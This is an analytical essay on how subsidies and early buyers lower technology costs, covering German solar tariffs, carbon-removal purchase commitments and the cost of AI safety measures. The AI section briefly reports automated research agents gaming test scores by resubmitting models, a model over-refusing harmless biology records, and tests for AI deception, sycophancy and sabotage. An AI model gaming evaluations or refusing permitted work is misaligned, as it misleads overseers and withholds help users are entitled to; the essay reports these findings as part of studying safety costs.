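The best-known estimate of the cost comes from economists at RWI, a research institute in Essen. Frondel, Schmidt and Vance (2014) put the subsidies at €108 billion in *Revisiting Germany's Solar Cell Promotion*. The article in IAEE Energy Forum cites them for a real net cost of more than €110 billion for panels installed from 2000 to 2015. The real net cost is the tariff payments minus the market value of the electricity, adjusted for inflation.

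The final cost of the support depends on the market price of power. Forty gigawatts of German panels produce about 36 terawatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour in the market price saves about €360 million a year in support. Power prices rose sharply in 2022, when the government also began to pay for the support from its own budget instead of the levy, as Clean Energy Wire reports. The guarantees for systems from 2012 run until 2032, so the final cost is not yet known.

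Part of the €110 billion was a transfer between Germans. If an owner receives €5,000 in support for a system that needed only €4,000 to be worth buying, the other €1,000 has gone from one German to another. The transfer may be unfair, especially to tenants, but it doesn't make the country poorer. Germany lost only the money it spent on panels and labour beyond what the electricity was worth.

RWI's economists thought Germans had got very little for their money. In *Germany's Solar Cell Promotion*, Frondel, Ritter and Schmidt (2008) called solar power one of the most expensive ways to cut greenhouse gases and recommended immediate and drastic cuts to the tariff. They also thought the effect on jobs was probably negative, because the money would have employed people elsewhere. Smith quotes RWI figures of €716 per tonne of carbon dioxide and €175,000 per solar worker, based on a net cost of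 €8.4 billion for 2008.

Smith objects that RWI counted the same money several times. He compares it to dividing a whole shopping bill by the number of apples and then again by the litres of milk. He is right that the two figures can't be added up, but each is still a fair measure of what its benefit would have cost if the subsidy had brought no other. Even at $100 a tonne, avoided emissions would have covered only about a tenth of the €716, and it's hard to see jobs covering the rest. So the case for the tariff depends mostly on whether it made panels cheaper.

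RWI also shared Lomborg's objection about the European Union's emissions cap, in force since 2005. Frondel and colleagues concluded that the tariff did not cut emissions beyond what the cap had already secured.

This is largely right for Europe in those years. Smith accepted that the cap seemed to fix European emissions, but answered that the tariff had made panels cheaper in countries with no cap, where people could then use less coal. The cap can also change, because politicians set it and may accept a lower one when clean power is cheap. Since 2019 the EU has moved surplus permits into a reserve, and it cancelled many of them in 2023, so some of the permits that German panels freed may never be used. But in weighing Germany's costs and benefits, it is sensible to assume that the panels on German roofs did little for the climate directly.

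That leaves Germany's share of the savings from cheaper panels. Germany bought about 13% of the panels in Gerarden's data for 2010 to 2015. Even with that share of the savings, it would have recovered its spending only if the world had saved nearly eight times as much as Germany spent. Its share of more recent purchases is much smaller. Unless one puts a very high value on side benefits such as skilled installers, Germany almost certainly paid more than it got back.

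### The account for the world

For the world as a whole, the subsidies were worthwhile if their total benefit was larger than their cost. Newbery (2018) calculated how much the experience gained from each new solar installation is worth to later buyers in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*.

An extra kilowatt installed today makes every later kilowatt slightly cheaper by moving it further down the experience curve. Before discounting, these savings add up to the difference between today's cost and the cost at the end of the period. Newbery assumes a learning rate of 22%, a discount rate of 3% and a floor below which costs can't fall. Under these assumptions, a kilowatt installed in 2010 saved later buyers $822, and one installed in 2015 saved them $472, or 45% of its cost.

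By 2015, Germany had contributed learning worth $28.9 billion, more than any other country. That was 21% of the world total, though Germany was responsible for 5% of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1950. The United States contributed 11% of the learning and was responsible for 25% of the emissions.

But $28.9 billion is only about a fifth of the cost, since €110 billion was worth roughly $145 billion at the time. Newbery considers his method conservative, and for Germany it is very conservative because he values all the panels installed there by 2010 at the 2010 rate, although manufacturers learned more from earlier ones. Valuing the roughly 10 GW installed before 2010 at a generous $3 a watt raises the German total to about $50 billion.

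That still isn't enough, and the later purchases look worst. Support for the 15 GW installed in 2011 and 2012 cost roughly €1,800 per kilowatt and produced learning worth about $700. By then the world had so many panels that another gigawatt made little difference to the price.

However, this calculation assumes that later purchases would have happened on the same schedule without Germany, when the whole growth of solar power might have started later. Newbery's other results allow a rough estimate of what such a delay would cost. In his main case, continuing to expand solar power worldwide from 2015 brings a net gain of $7.3 million for every megawatt that already existed, or about $1.7 trillion in all, including the value of avoided carbon dioxide. If the same expansion had happened a year later, that gain would have been worth about 3% less, a loss of $50 billion. By this estimate, Germany's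 $145 billion was worth spending if it made solar power cheap at least three years sooner.

| Assumptions | Net gain from solar after 2015 | Cost of a one-year delay | Head start that would justify $145 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newbery's main case (carbon dioxide at $37.50 a tonne) | $1.7 trillion | $50 billion | 3 years |
| Carbon dioxide at $100 a tonne | $4.6 trillion | $135 billion | 1 year |
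| Discount rate of 5% instead of 3% | $0.8 trillion | $37 billion | 4 years |
| Learning rate of 18% and slower growth | $0.4 trillion | $11 billion | 17 years |

The last row matters because an 18% learning rate is plausible. Newbery takes this alternative rate from studies that try to separate the effect of experience from that of research. With that rate and growth of 15% a year instead of 25%, the world gains only $1.18 for each dollar it spends on solar power, compared with $1.58 in the main case. Starting slightly earlier is then worth little. However, the gain could be higher, because Newbery calls his carbon value pessimistically low and many recent estimates are above $100.

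Nobody has measured how much sooner solar power became cheap because of Germany's subsidies, but the experience curve gives a starting point. At the end of 2010 the world had 47 GW of solar capacity, 17.4 GW of it in Germany. Without the German panels it would have had about 30 GW, and at the usual growth of 30% a year it would have needed almost two more years to reach 47 GW.

The size of the delay depends on why other countries bought panels. If they would have bought the same amounts regardless of price, the delay would have shrunk to about eight months by 2015. If they bought because panels had become cheap, it would have stayed at almost two years.

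The true figure may be higher. German demand persuaded companies to build silicon plants and panel factories that they might not have built for a market half the size. The tariff also inspired schemes in more than 50 countries, including especially large ones in Japan and China, according to *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025). But some of those countries would have supported solar power anyway, and during the silicon shortage German buyers took panels that others would have bought. A head start of one to three years seems reasonable, though it's a guess. That is enough to justify the cost at $100 a tonne, but probably not in Newbery's main case.

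### Could Germany have paid less?

Whether the subsidies were worth it also depends on their $145 billion cost, and Germany could have bought many of the same panels for less. Von Ditfurth and Rausch, from the German research institute ZEW, studied small systems on private homes from 2012 to 2021. Homeowners paid for their systems upfront and received the tariff over 20 years. If people care much less about later income than about money today, paying them over 20 years is an expensive way to persuade them to buy solar panels.

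To find out how much less homeowners care about a solar system's future income than about its price, von Ditfurth and Rausch compared homeowners' responses to changes in each. They also used the timing of purchases, such as a rush in July 2012 just before a large cut in the tariff. They estimate that homeowners discounted future income at 8.7% a year, far above market interest rates, and valued a euro of future benefits at only 67 cents.

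The government could borrow at about 2%, so it would have done better to pay the whole subsidy at installation. Von Ditfurth and Rausch calculate that grants worth €4.8 billion would have led to as many systems as tariff payments worth €7.5 billion, a saving of 36%. That saving is uncertain because the true rate, estimated at 8.7%, could be anywhere from about 4 to 13%. But an owner who has already been paid has less reason to keep the panels working, so Newbery prefers to pay for electricity delivered.

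The ZEW paper doesn't cover the expensive early systems or put a value on learning, so it can't show whether the policy was worthwhile. But a 36% saving on the whole bill would have reduced it to about €70 billion and shortened the head start needed in Newbery's main case from three years to less than two. Keeping a limit on volume in 2010 would also have helped, by cutting the purchases from which manufacturers learned least per euro.

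### Who was right about Germany?

Lomborg was right that Germans paid a great deal, that the factories went to China, and that, under the cap, panels in Bavaria did little to reduce Europe's emissions. But he looked for the benefit in Europe, and so wrongly concluded that the spending had not reduced carbon dioxide emissions. If the tariff brought cheap panels forward by even a year, most of the reduction took place in countries like China, India and Pakistan.

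Kupers was right that Germany paid much of the cost for everybody else. It's less clear that Germans chose to. They voted for an industry, for clean power and for payments to people with suitable roofs, and the cost then grew far beyond what anyone had forecast. I still narrowly agree with Kupers that the world gained, but only because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is probably worth a good deal more than the $37.50 in Newbery's main case.

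## Ways for several payers to share the cost

Germany paid for much of the fall in solar prices, but other countries paid too. Japan had subsidized rooftop systems since the 1990s and was the largest market before Germany. Spain bought more panels than any other country in 2008, Italy did so in 2011, and China has been the largest buyer since 2013. These governments had no agreement to share the cost. Other governments and companies have since tried to arrange cost sharing in advance, with mixed results.

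### One country after another

Each government in the solar sequence made commitments only to people in its own country, under its own law. It owed money once someone installed a panel or fed power into the grid. The governments made no promises to each other, and each could stop supporting new systems whenever it liked. Spain even cut payments for systems that were already running.

In 2013 there were good reasons to think this would never make solar power cheap enough. *The dynamics of technology diffusion and the impacts of climate policy instruments* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2013) simulated the power sector in 21 regions up to 2050. In its model, investors choose between 24 kinds of power plant mainly by cost. A technology's cost falls as the world builds more of it, but a young industry can only grow gradually because it starts with few factories.

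Mercure and colleagues tested ten sets of policies. When every region combined feed-in tariffs and other subsidies with a carbon price that rose as high as $400 a tonne, power-sector emissions in 2050 were 46% below their 1990 level. When only rich countries adopted these policies, the other countries took up almost no new technology, and emissions were 204% above the 1990 level. Mercure and colleagues concluded that new technologies needed more early buying than Germany or even the whole of Europe could provide, and that only "a concerted global climate policy effort" could bring costs down far enough.

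Solar costs then fell much faster than in the simulation. Even with strong policies in every region, the simulated cost of solar power fell by only somewhat more than half between 2008 and 2050. Andres (2023), in *Industrial policy and global public goods provision*, reports that the price of panels fell by 75% between 2010 and 2015 alone. Panels are only part of the cost of solar power, but she reports that the full cost also fell, from more than 50 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to about 10 cents in 2016.

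Solar power became cheap without a worldwide agreement. But this doesn't show that Europe could have done it alone, because China also paid, first for factories and later for panels, so the scenario in which only rich countries act never happened. Mercure and colleagues were also asking how to cut emissions from electricity by 90%, which cheap panels haven't done yet.

The sequence worked because each buyer reduced the cost left for the next one. Nobody planned it, and it could have stalled if the next government had decided to wait for someone else. Solar power is also a biased example because people study it for its success. A technology that lost its only large buyer after two doublings would attract much less attention, so we can't infer from solar how often such a sequence succeeds.

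### What a trade agreement should allow

Andres asks what governments should agree on when they trade a clean technology. Her model has two countries, two periods and one firm in each country. In an invented example, the leading country's firm can make a panel for $100 and the lagging country's firm can make one for $140. If the lagging firm makes any panels in the first period, its cost falls to $100 in the second. At a price of $P$ dollars, each country buys $200 - P$ panels per period, and every panel helps the climate in both countries.

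With free trade and no subsidies, the leading firm sells to everyone at just under $140, the price at which the lagging firm would enter the market. The lagging firm never makes a panel, so it never learns, and the price stays the same in the second period.

If the countries don't trade in the first period, each firm has a monopoly at home, and prices rise to $150 in the leading country and $170 in the lagging one. But the lagging firm gains experience, so when trade opens in the second period, two equally good firms compete and the price falls to $100.

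| Policy | Panels sold over both periods | Gain to buyers in the leading country | Gain to buyers in the lagging country | Leading firm's profit | Lagging firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 240 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $9,600 | $0 |
| No trade in the first period | 280 | $6,250 | $5,450 | $2,500 | $900 |
| Free trade, with a subsidy on offer to the lagging firm | 400 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

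Buyers in both countries gain from the temporary trade ban, even though they pay more at first, but the leading firm loses most of its profit. If each country gets half of the climate benefit, the leading country gains overall only if each panel's global climate benefit is worth more than about $220. If the lagging firm's cost is only $120, the ban does harm, because it reduces the number of panels people buy from 320 to 290.

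In the last row, the lagging country creates competition without closing the border by offering its firm a subsidy of almost $40 a panel. That firm could then sell for about $100, so the leading firm has to charge about $100 from the start. The leading firm still makes every panel, so the lagging country never has to pay the subsidy. The leading country now gains overall if a panel is worth more than $40 to the world's climate, which is a much easier condition to meet.

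Producer subsidies work badly on their own. Suppose both firms can make panels for $100, and each panel brings $160 in climate benefits, half to each country. If each government subsidizes its own buyers, it will pay them $80 a panel, and each country will buy 180 panels. But a subsidy to producers lowers the price in both countries, so the government that pays it also subsidizes panels bought abroad. Each government would rather let the other pay, and they end up offering no more than one country would if it had to supply and subsidize both markets. In this example, that is $20 a panel, and each country buys only 120.

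Andres therefore favours a trade agreement that explicitly permits producer subsidies, alongside subsidies for buyers. In her model, governments choose this combination on their own, and buyers get the prices they would get under perfect competition. Governments still free-ride, because each ignores the benefit to the other country. A promise to pay more wouldn't last, because each government would gain by breaking it in the second period and, foreseeing this, neither would keep it in the first.

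Trade law has no exception for producer subsidies that help the whole world, and the United States and the European Union imposed duties on subsidized Chinese panels. Andres suggests those governments may have cared more about their manufacturers' lost profits than about cheap panels.

Andres's model fits the solar industry only loosely. The ten largest panel makers' share of shipments fell from 88% in 2000 to 53% in 2015 as Chinese firms entered, but she warns that competition was only one of many reasons for falling prices. No firm in Gerarden's data was close to a monopoly after 2010. In the outcome Andres prefers, the lagging firm never makes a panel, but in reality Chinese firms took over most of the market. The argument may suit batteries better, since the ten largest makers of electric-car batteries had 92% of that market in 2022.

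### A pledge to double research

Governments have made one large agreement to pay for clean technology, though it covered research and not purchases. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, twenty countries launched Mission Innovation. Under its founding statement, each country "will seek to double" its public spending on clean energy research over five years. Eco-Business' *20 major economies to double clean energy R&D* put the countries' combined spending at about $10 billion, to rise to $20 billion. The United States was to add $6.4 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *20 Countries, Including the U.S., Back Greater Investment in Clean Energy* (2016).

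A country that missed its target faced no penalty. Members agreed to report their spending to each other, but that didn't settle whether they were keeping the pledge. IISD, a Canadian think tank, reported on a 2019 evaluation that counted an extra $4.6 billion a year and considered the members on track. ITIF's *Omission Innovation 2.0*, also from 2019, counted an increase of only $2.6 billion and said they were falling far short.

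The second view proved right. ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) found that spending had risen by 16% among the 19 members with data. Only the United Kingdom had doubled its spending, and six members had cut theirs.

The pledge still seems to have had some effect. ScienceBlog's *Competition with China a driving force for clean energy funding* describes a study that found significant funding increases in eight major economies for at least three years after the launch. Governments cited Mission Innovation in their documents as a reason for the extra money.

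Most governments didn't deliver the extra research funding that Mission Innovation asked them for, which is a problem for Lomborg's view that governments should fund research first and buy panels later. Research budgets need regular approval, so a new government can easily cut them. Germany's tariff was harder to undo because the law guaranteed payments for 20 years and electricity customers covered the cost.

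### Promising to buy before anyone can supply

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price, or spend a set sum on it, once someone can supply it. The first one covered vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. To qualify, a manufacturer had to have an approved vaccine and offer it to poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors topped up the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses.

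The donors took little risk of paying for a vaccine that never arrived, and the price ceiling passed the savings on to later buyers. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* credits the arrangement with speeding up the vaccines and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But drug companies had nearly finished developing the first of these vaccines before the donors signed, so the money probably did more to expand manufacturing than to spur invention.

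The company Frontier applies the idea to carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. Methods include filtering the air with machines, spreading crushed rock on fields and burying plant waste. Frontier's members decide how much to spend, and its staff choose suppliers and negotiate contracts for them. Small suppliers can get between $250,000 and $1.5 million up front. Under larger contracts, usually for $10 million to $50 million, members pay an agreed price for each tonne only when the supplier delivers it, so they lose little if the technology fails.

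Google, Meta, the payments company Stripe and other founders launched Frontier in 2022 with a pledge of about $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026, Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced another $915 million for contracts that can run until 2040, bringing the total to $1.8 billion. Axios' *Carbon removal group boosts spending, adds Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic joined at the same time, but that Meta has left. Members can therefore leave, but suppliers can still rely on signed contracts.

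Most of the money has been promised but not yet paid. Frontier's *Progress* page for October 2026 lists contracts worth $679 million for about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removal, an average of $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, which the world emits in a little over a minute. That is 5% of what they had sold, worth about $34 million at the average price.

There is little sign yet that early purchases have lowered prices. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, collected average contract prices across the market for 2024 and 2025. The price of removal by machines that filter the air rose from $315 to $593 a tonne, and removal with crushed rock rose from $303 to $407. Adding alkaline minerals to rivers and seas fell from $451 to $279. These averages come from a small number of public deals, so they are weak evidence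 about costs. Frontier expects air filtering to cost $200 to $300 a tonne at very large scale, and most other methods $60 to $200.

### Why the companies pay

Each company's share of the worldwide benefit from cheap carbon removal must be tiny. Frontier's buyers get no financial return, but they can count the tonnes they buy against their own emissions. Johnstone and colleagues find that most demand for carbon removal comes from companies that have voluntarily pledged to reach net-zero emissions.

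Those pledges explain only part of the price. A company that only wanted removed carbon to count in its accounts could have bought biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, for about $136 a tonne in 2025. A company that pays $370 spends $234 more per tonne. Part of that difference buys more durable storage, since Frontier looks for methods that keep carbon out of the air for more than 1,000 years. The rest is closer to a buy-down cost, money spent in the hope of making later tonnes cheaper.

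Anthropic's membership is harder to explain because, according to the climate news site Heatmap, it had made no public climate commitment when it joined. It may want a good reputation, or its leaders may simply care about the climate. Outsiders also can't tell how much any member is giving up, because Frontier doesn't disclose how much each company contributes, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), an article from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

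A company that buys carbon removal to bring down its price has reason to continue until the price is low, but one that buys to meet a climate target can stop once it has enough tonnes, even if they are still expensive. Microsoft buys carbon removal on its own and has bought far more than all of Frontier's members together. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had told suppliers that new purchases were on hold, in one case for financial reasons. Microsoft replied that its programme "has not ended", but it has also said that its past purchases may be enough to meet its climate target, according to CNA.

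### Are a few voluntary buyers enough?

Microsoft accounted for 78.5% of all disclosed purchases of durable carbon removal up to April 2026, according to *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026). Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026) reports that most other major buyers have committed to less than 2 million tonnes each, against Microsoft's 36 million. Purchases by companies other than Microsoft and Frontier's members grew by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025, but from a very low base. The 24 companies in a newer European buyers' club have signed or planned deals worth more than €120 million, according to The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push*.

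The learning-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how far these sales could lower the cost of removal. CNA puts total sales at 49 million tonnes, worth about $12 billion. Suppose removal costs $370 a tonne at 2 million tonnes delivered, roughly the total so far. If suppliers deliver everything they have sold, cumulative production will double about 4.6 times. The cost would fall to about $130 a tonne at a learning rate of 20%, but only to about $230 at 10%.

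The total buy-down cost of reaching $100 a tonne would be about $5 billion at the higher learning rate and $195 billion at the lower one. Voluntary buyers might pay the first sum but surely not the second. Nobody knows the true rate, and the calculation understates the cost because it treats very different methods as one technology. Experience with biochar, which makes up most of the deliveries so far, probably does little to make air filters cheaper.

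Suppliers may also fail to deliver. Rink finds that they have delivered only about 3% of the tonnes they have sold. Many of the contracts are recent and run for years, but a supplier that can't raise money to build its plant won't deliver anything. Investors are less willing to fund a plant if its largest customer may not buy again.

Even a low price wouldn't create enough demand for carbon removal. A household buys a cheap solar panel to save money on electricity, but hardly anyone would buy a tonne of carbon removal for its own sake, even at $100. Frontier estimates that removing billions of tonnes a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars annually, and it expects governments to provide most of the demand. It now signs a contract only if it can see how government policy might cover the cost by the time the contract ends. Several governments have begun to create such demand, but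 Rink doesn't expect them to replace purchases on Microsoft's scale before 2029.

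## What makes AI safety techniques cheaper, and how they spread

The cost of AI safety is harder to track than that of solar panels or carbon removal because AI safety isn't sold in units like watts or tonnes. This cost is usually called the *safety tax*, meaning the extra money, computing power, delay or lost performance that a developer bears to make an AI system safer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer has no reason to release the less safe version, while at the maximum, making the system safe removes all its usefulness.

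In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, separates lost performance, the expense of development, and the time it takes to get a model ready for release. The comparison with solar power is easier if the expense is split further into one-off research, computing power for each query, and the staff who run the tests and watch the results. Together with lost performance and delayed release, that makes five parts.

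Some safety techniques get cheaper per query as a developer gains customers. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* records his point that development costs may have little to do with the size of the model. If a company spends $10 million on research and answers a billion queries, the research costs one cent per query. If it answers a trillion, the research costs a thousandth of a cent per query. A filter that checks every query uses computing power each time, so its total cost rises with the number of queries.

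Nobody seems to have measured a learning rate for any of the five parts. The evidence is before-and-after comparisons, many of which Anthropic published about its own products.

### A safety technique that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People compare a model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Further training then steers the first model towards answers that score well.

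OpenAI used this on GPT-3, a language model it had trained to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) measures the computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training on example answers took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, so together they added less than 2%.

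In return, OpenAI got a model that users found much more helpful, a bigger improvement than making the model 100 times larger. Even a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to use RLHF, which probably explains most of its spread. The same paper warned that developers might not adopt techniques with a high tax.

Research also reduced the computing time this kind of training needs. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares the standard method, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, with methods that use a fixed set of answers. With 100,000 samples, the standard method took 730 hours on one advanced chip and the others took 65. The true saving may be smaller, because the researchers hadn't fully optimized the standard method. The saving came from a different design rather than from experience with the old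 one, so it isn't a learning rate.

### The falling cost of a filter

Anthropic guards its Claude models with *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read conversations and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer queries. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on answering queries, that would cost $237 million a year. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor adds roughly 1%, which would cost the same company about $10 million.

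Part of this fall comes from the switch to a larger model. The 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% is for Claude Opus 4. A larger model uses more computing power to answer, so the same classifiers would add a smaller percentage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it measures each new design against the previous one.

| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
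|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, better classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving is about 29-fold compared with the previous system. The 40-fold saving that Anthropic's researchers advertise compares the last row with the second. The filter also got harder to defeat in testing, so the saving didn't come from weaker protection.

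The design in the second row uses more compute because a bigger model now checks the answers. Most of the later savings come from checking fewer conversations closely. In the third design, a classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a better classifier. This change, a newer model and more efficient software together cut the compute needed by a factor of 5.4.

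The last design replaces the cheap classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word). A small separate model needs about 8 billion. In earlier work by Anthropic, a small separate model added about 25% to the computation needed to answer, while the best method that reused existing computation added only as much as one extra layer of the guarded model.

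A learning rate calculated from the fall from 100 to 3.5 would be misleading, because the savings came mostly from redesign. Calculating it would also require the total number of queries screened, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If that total had doubled ten times between the two systems, the rate would be 28%, and if it had doubled twenty times, 15%. This looks more like Lomborg's advice to do the research first than like Germany's use of subsidies to bring down the price of solar power.

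Large-scale use did help with one thing, measuring how often the system refuses queries. The new system refuses one query in 2,000, so a developer that tested it on 5,000 conversations would expect to see two or three refusals. Only a company with a lot of traffic can tell whether a change raises or lowers such a low rate.

### Who bears the lost performance

An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The researchers cut refusals to 1.74% by improving the training data and adjusting the thresholds, without changing the rules about what to block.

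After that, the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. The 2025 system, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, few enough that the increase could be due to chance. Anthropic reports that refusals have since dropped by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table compares the designs more directly and shows a drop of about a third, with the cheapest design having a slightly higher refusal rate than the two before it.

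An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a preprint on screening biological designs for danger, tested models on 844 records, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless records, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. They refused similar shares of the toxins (83% for Sonnet and 76% for Opus), so Sonnet's extra refusals added little safety. A biologist might find Sonnet almost useless for this work even if most other customers never notice a refusal.

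### Can research and testing become cheaper?

There is less evidence about delay than about the other parts of the tax. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* points out that a technique can be cheap and perform well but still be ready too late. Its example is training AI systems to have human values, which AI Impacts expects to take longer to get right than other approaches.

Automation could lower delay, research and staff costs, which all depend on how quickly people can find a fix and check that it works. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on a known research problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. Several copies of Claude then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 for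 each hour a copy worked.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something closer to everyday safety work. They picked ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and assigned five Claude agents to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received the model's score on several public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. Methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities didn't count.

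Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one human's eight-hour day, although the $960 doesn't include the chips for training. (The fall from $22 to $4 isn't a learning rate either, because the $22 did include training.)

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans couldn't revise theirs after seeing a score. But for a developer deciding how to spend its money, being able to try 150 methods cheaply is most of the agents' appeal.

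The same approach might shorten the wait before release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The winning method used training examples about 15,000 times more efficiently than Anthropic's normal procedure, according to the company. That comparison is too generous, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score the researchers reported and had to address only ten failures, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others.

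A more serious doubt is whether cheap, automated research can be trusted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of AI safety research relies on judgments that are hard to check. Automated research could then look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leading a developer to release an unsafe model believing it is safe.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures for which good tests already exist. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They also expect harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days. Each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, and safety might improve more slowly than the models' abilities. For now, automation has lowered the cost of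 fixing failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### How techniques reach other developers

A competitor can learn a safety technique from a published paper for almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues describe their classifiers in enough detail for another company to try the design, including the formulas for training the probe. They also note that OpenAI had described its own two-stage filter in 2025, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology for closer inspection. Each company could read what the other had done, though this doesn't prove that either copied the other.

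Open code saves more work than a paper, because users don't have to build anything from a description. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running such tests. Inspect now has more than 240 contributors and a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, tried Inspect for three months and then replaced its own software with it, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to develop. METR, which also tests models, built its platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it.

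Inspect is nearly a pure public good. Users who improve the code also give something back to AISI, which later buyers of solar panels never did for German households.

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates another part of the work. One AI model sets up awkward situations for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for bad behaviour. The launch announcement, *Petri*, describes testing 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* also mentions a collaboration with OpenAI.

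A company may hesitate to judge its models by a competitor's test. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of Petri, its AI test tool, to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral.

People carry knowledge between organisations too, as engineers did in the solar industry. Leike later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++*. J.J. Allaire created Inspect and is a founder of Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri. These are only examples, and nobody has estimated how much of one developer's safety experience reaches the others. Irwin and Klenow made that kind of estimate for memory chips.

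Secrecy is one thing that can stop a technique from spreading. Anthropic built some of its classifiers on an unnamed internal model and trained them partly on attempts to defeat its filters. It has a good reason not to share all of this, since the material would help attackers. A competitor would have to collect its own material, and Anthropic paid testers $95,000 for that kind of work in one early programme.

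Another obstacle is that the cheapest filter, a probe, is tied to one model because it reads that model's internal numbers. Anthropic trained one probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and used another for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A competitor can copy the method but has to train its own probe. A small firm that rents access to someone else's model usually can't see the internal numbers at all, so it is left with a separate classifier, which costs more but reads only text and can in principle guard any company's model. Probes are harder to transfer than classifiers, much as solar installers' experience mostly stayed in its home country while panels crossed borders easily.

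Finally, a developer may lack the expertise to use what others give away. AISI says serious testing requires a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to keep track of calls to AI companies' models, and enough computing power. It found that teams rarely document this work and that each new team starts from scratch. AISI therefore published an Engineering Playbook that explains its methods and links to the code where it can.

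### Why a cheap safeguard differs from a cheap panel

A household buys a cheap solar panel to lower its electricity bill, but a filter that adds 1% to an AI developer's costs doesn't save the developer money, and it turns a few customers away. As with carbon removal, the people it protects are mostly strangers who will never know about it.

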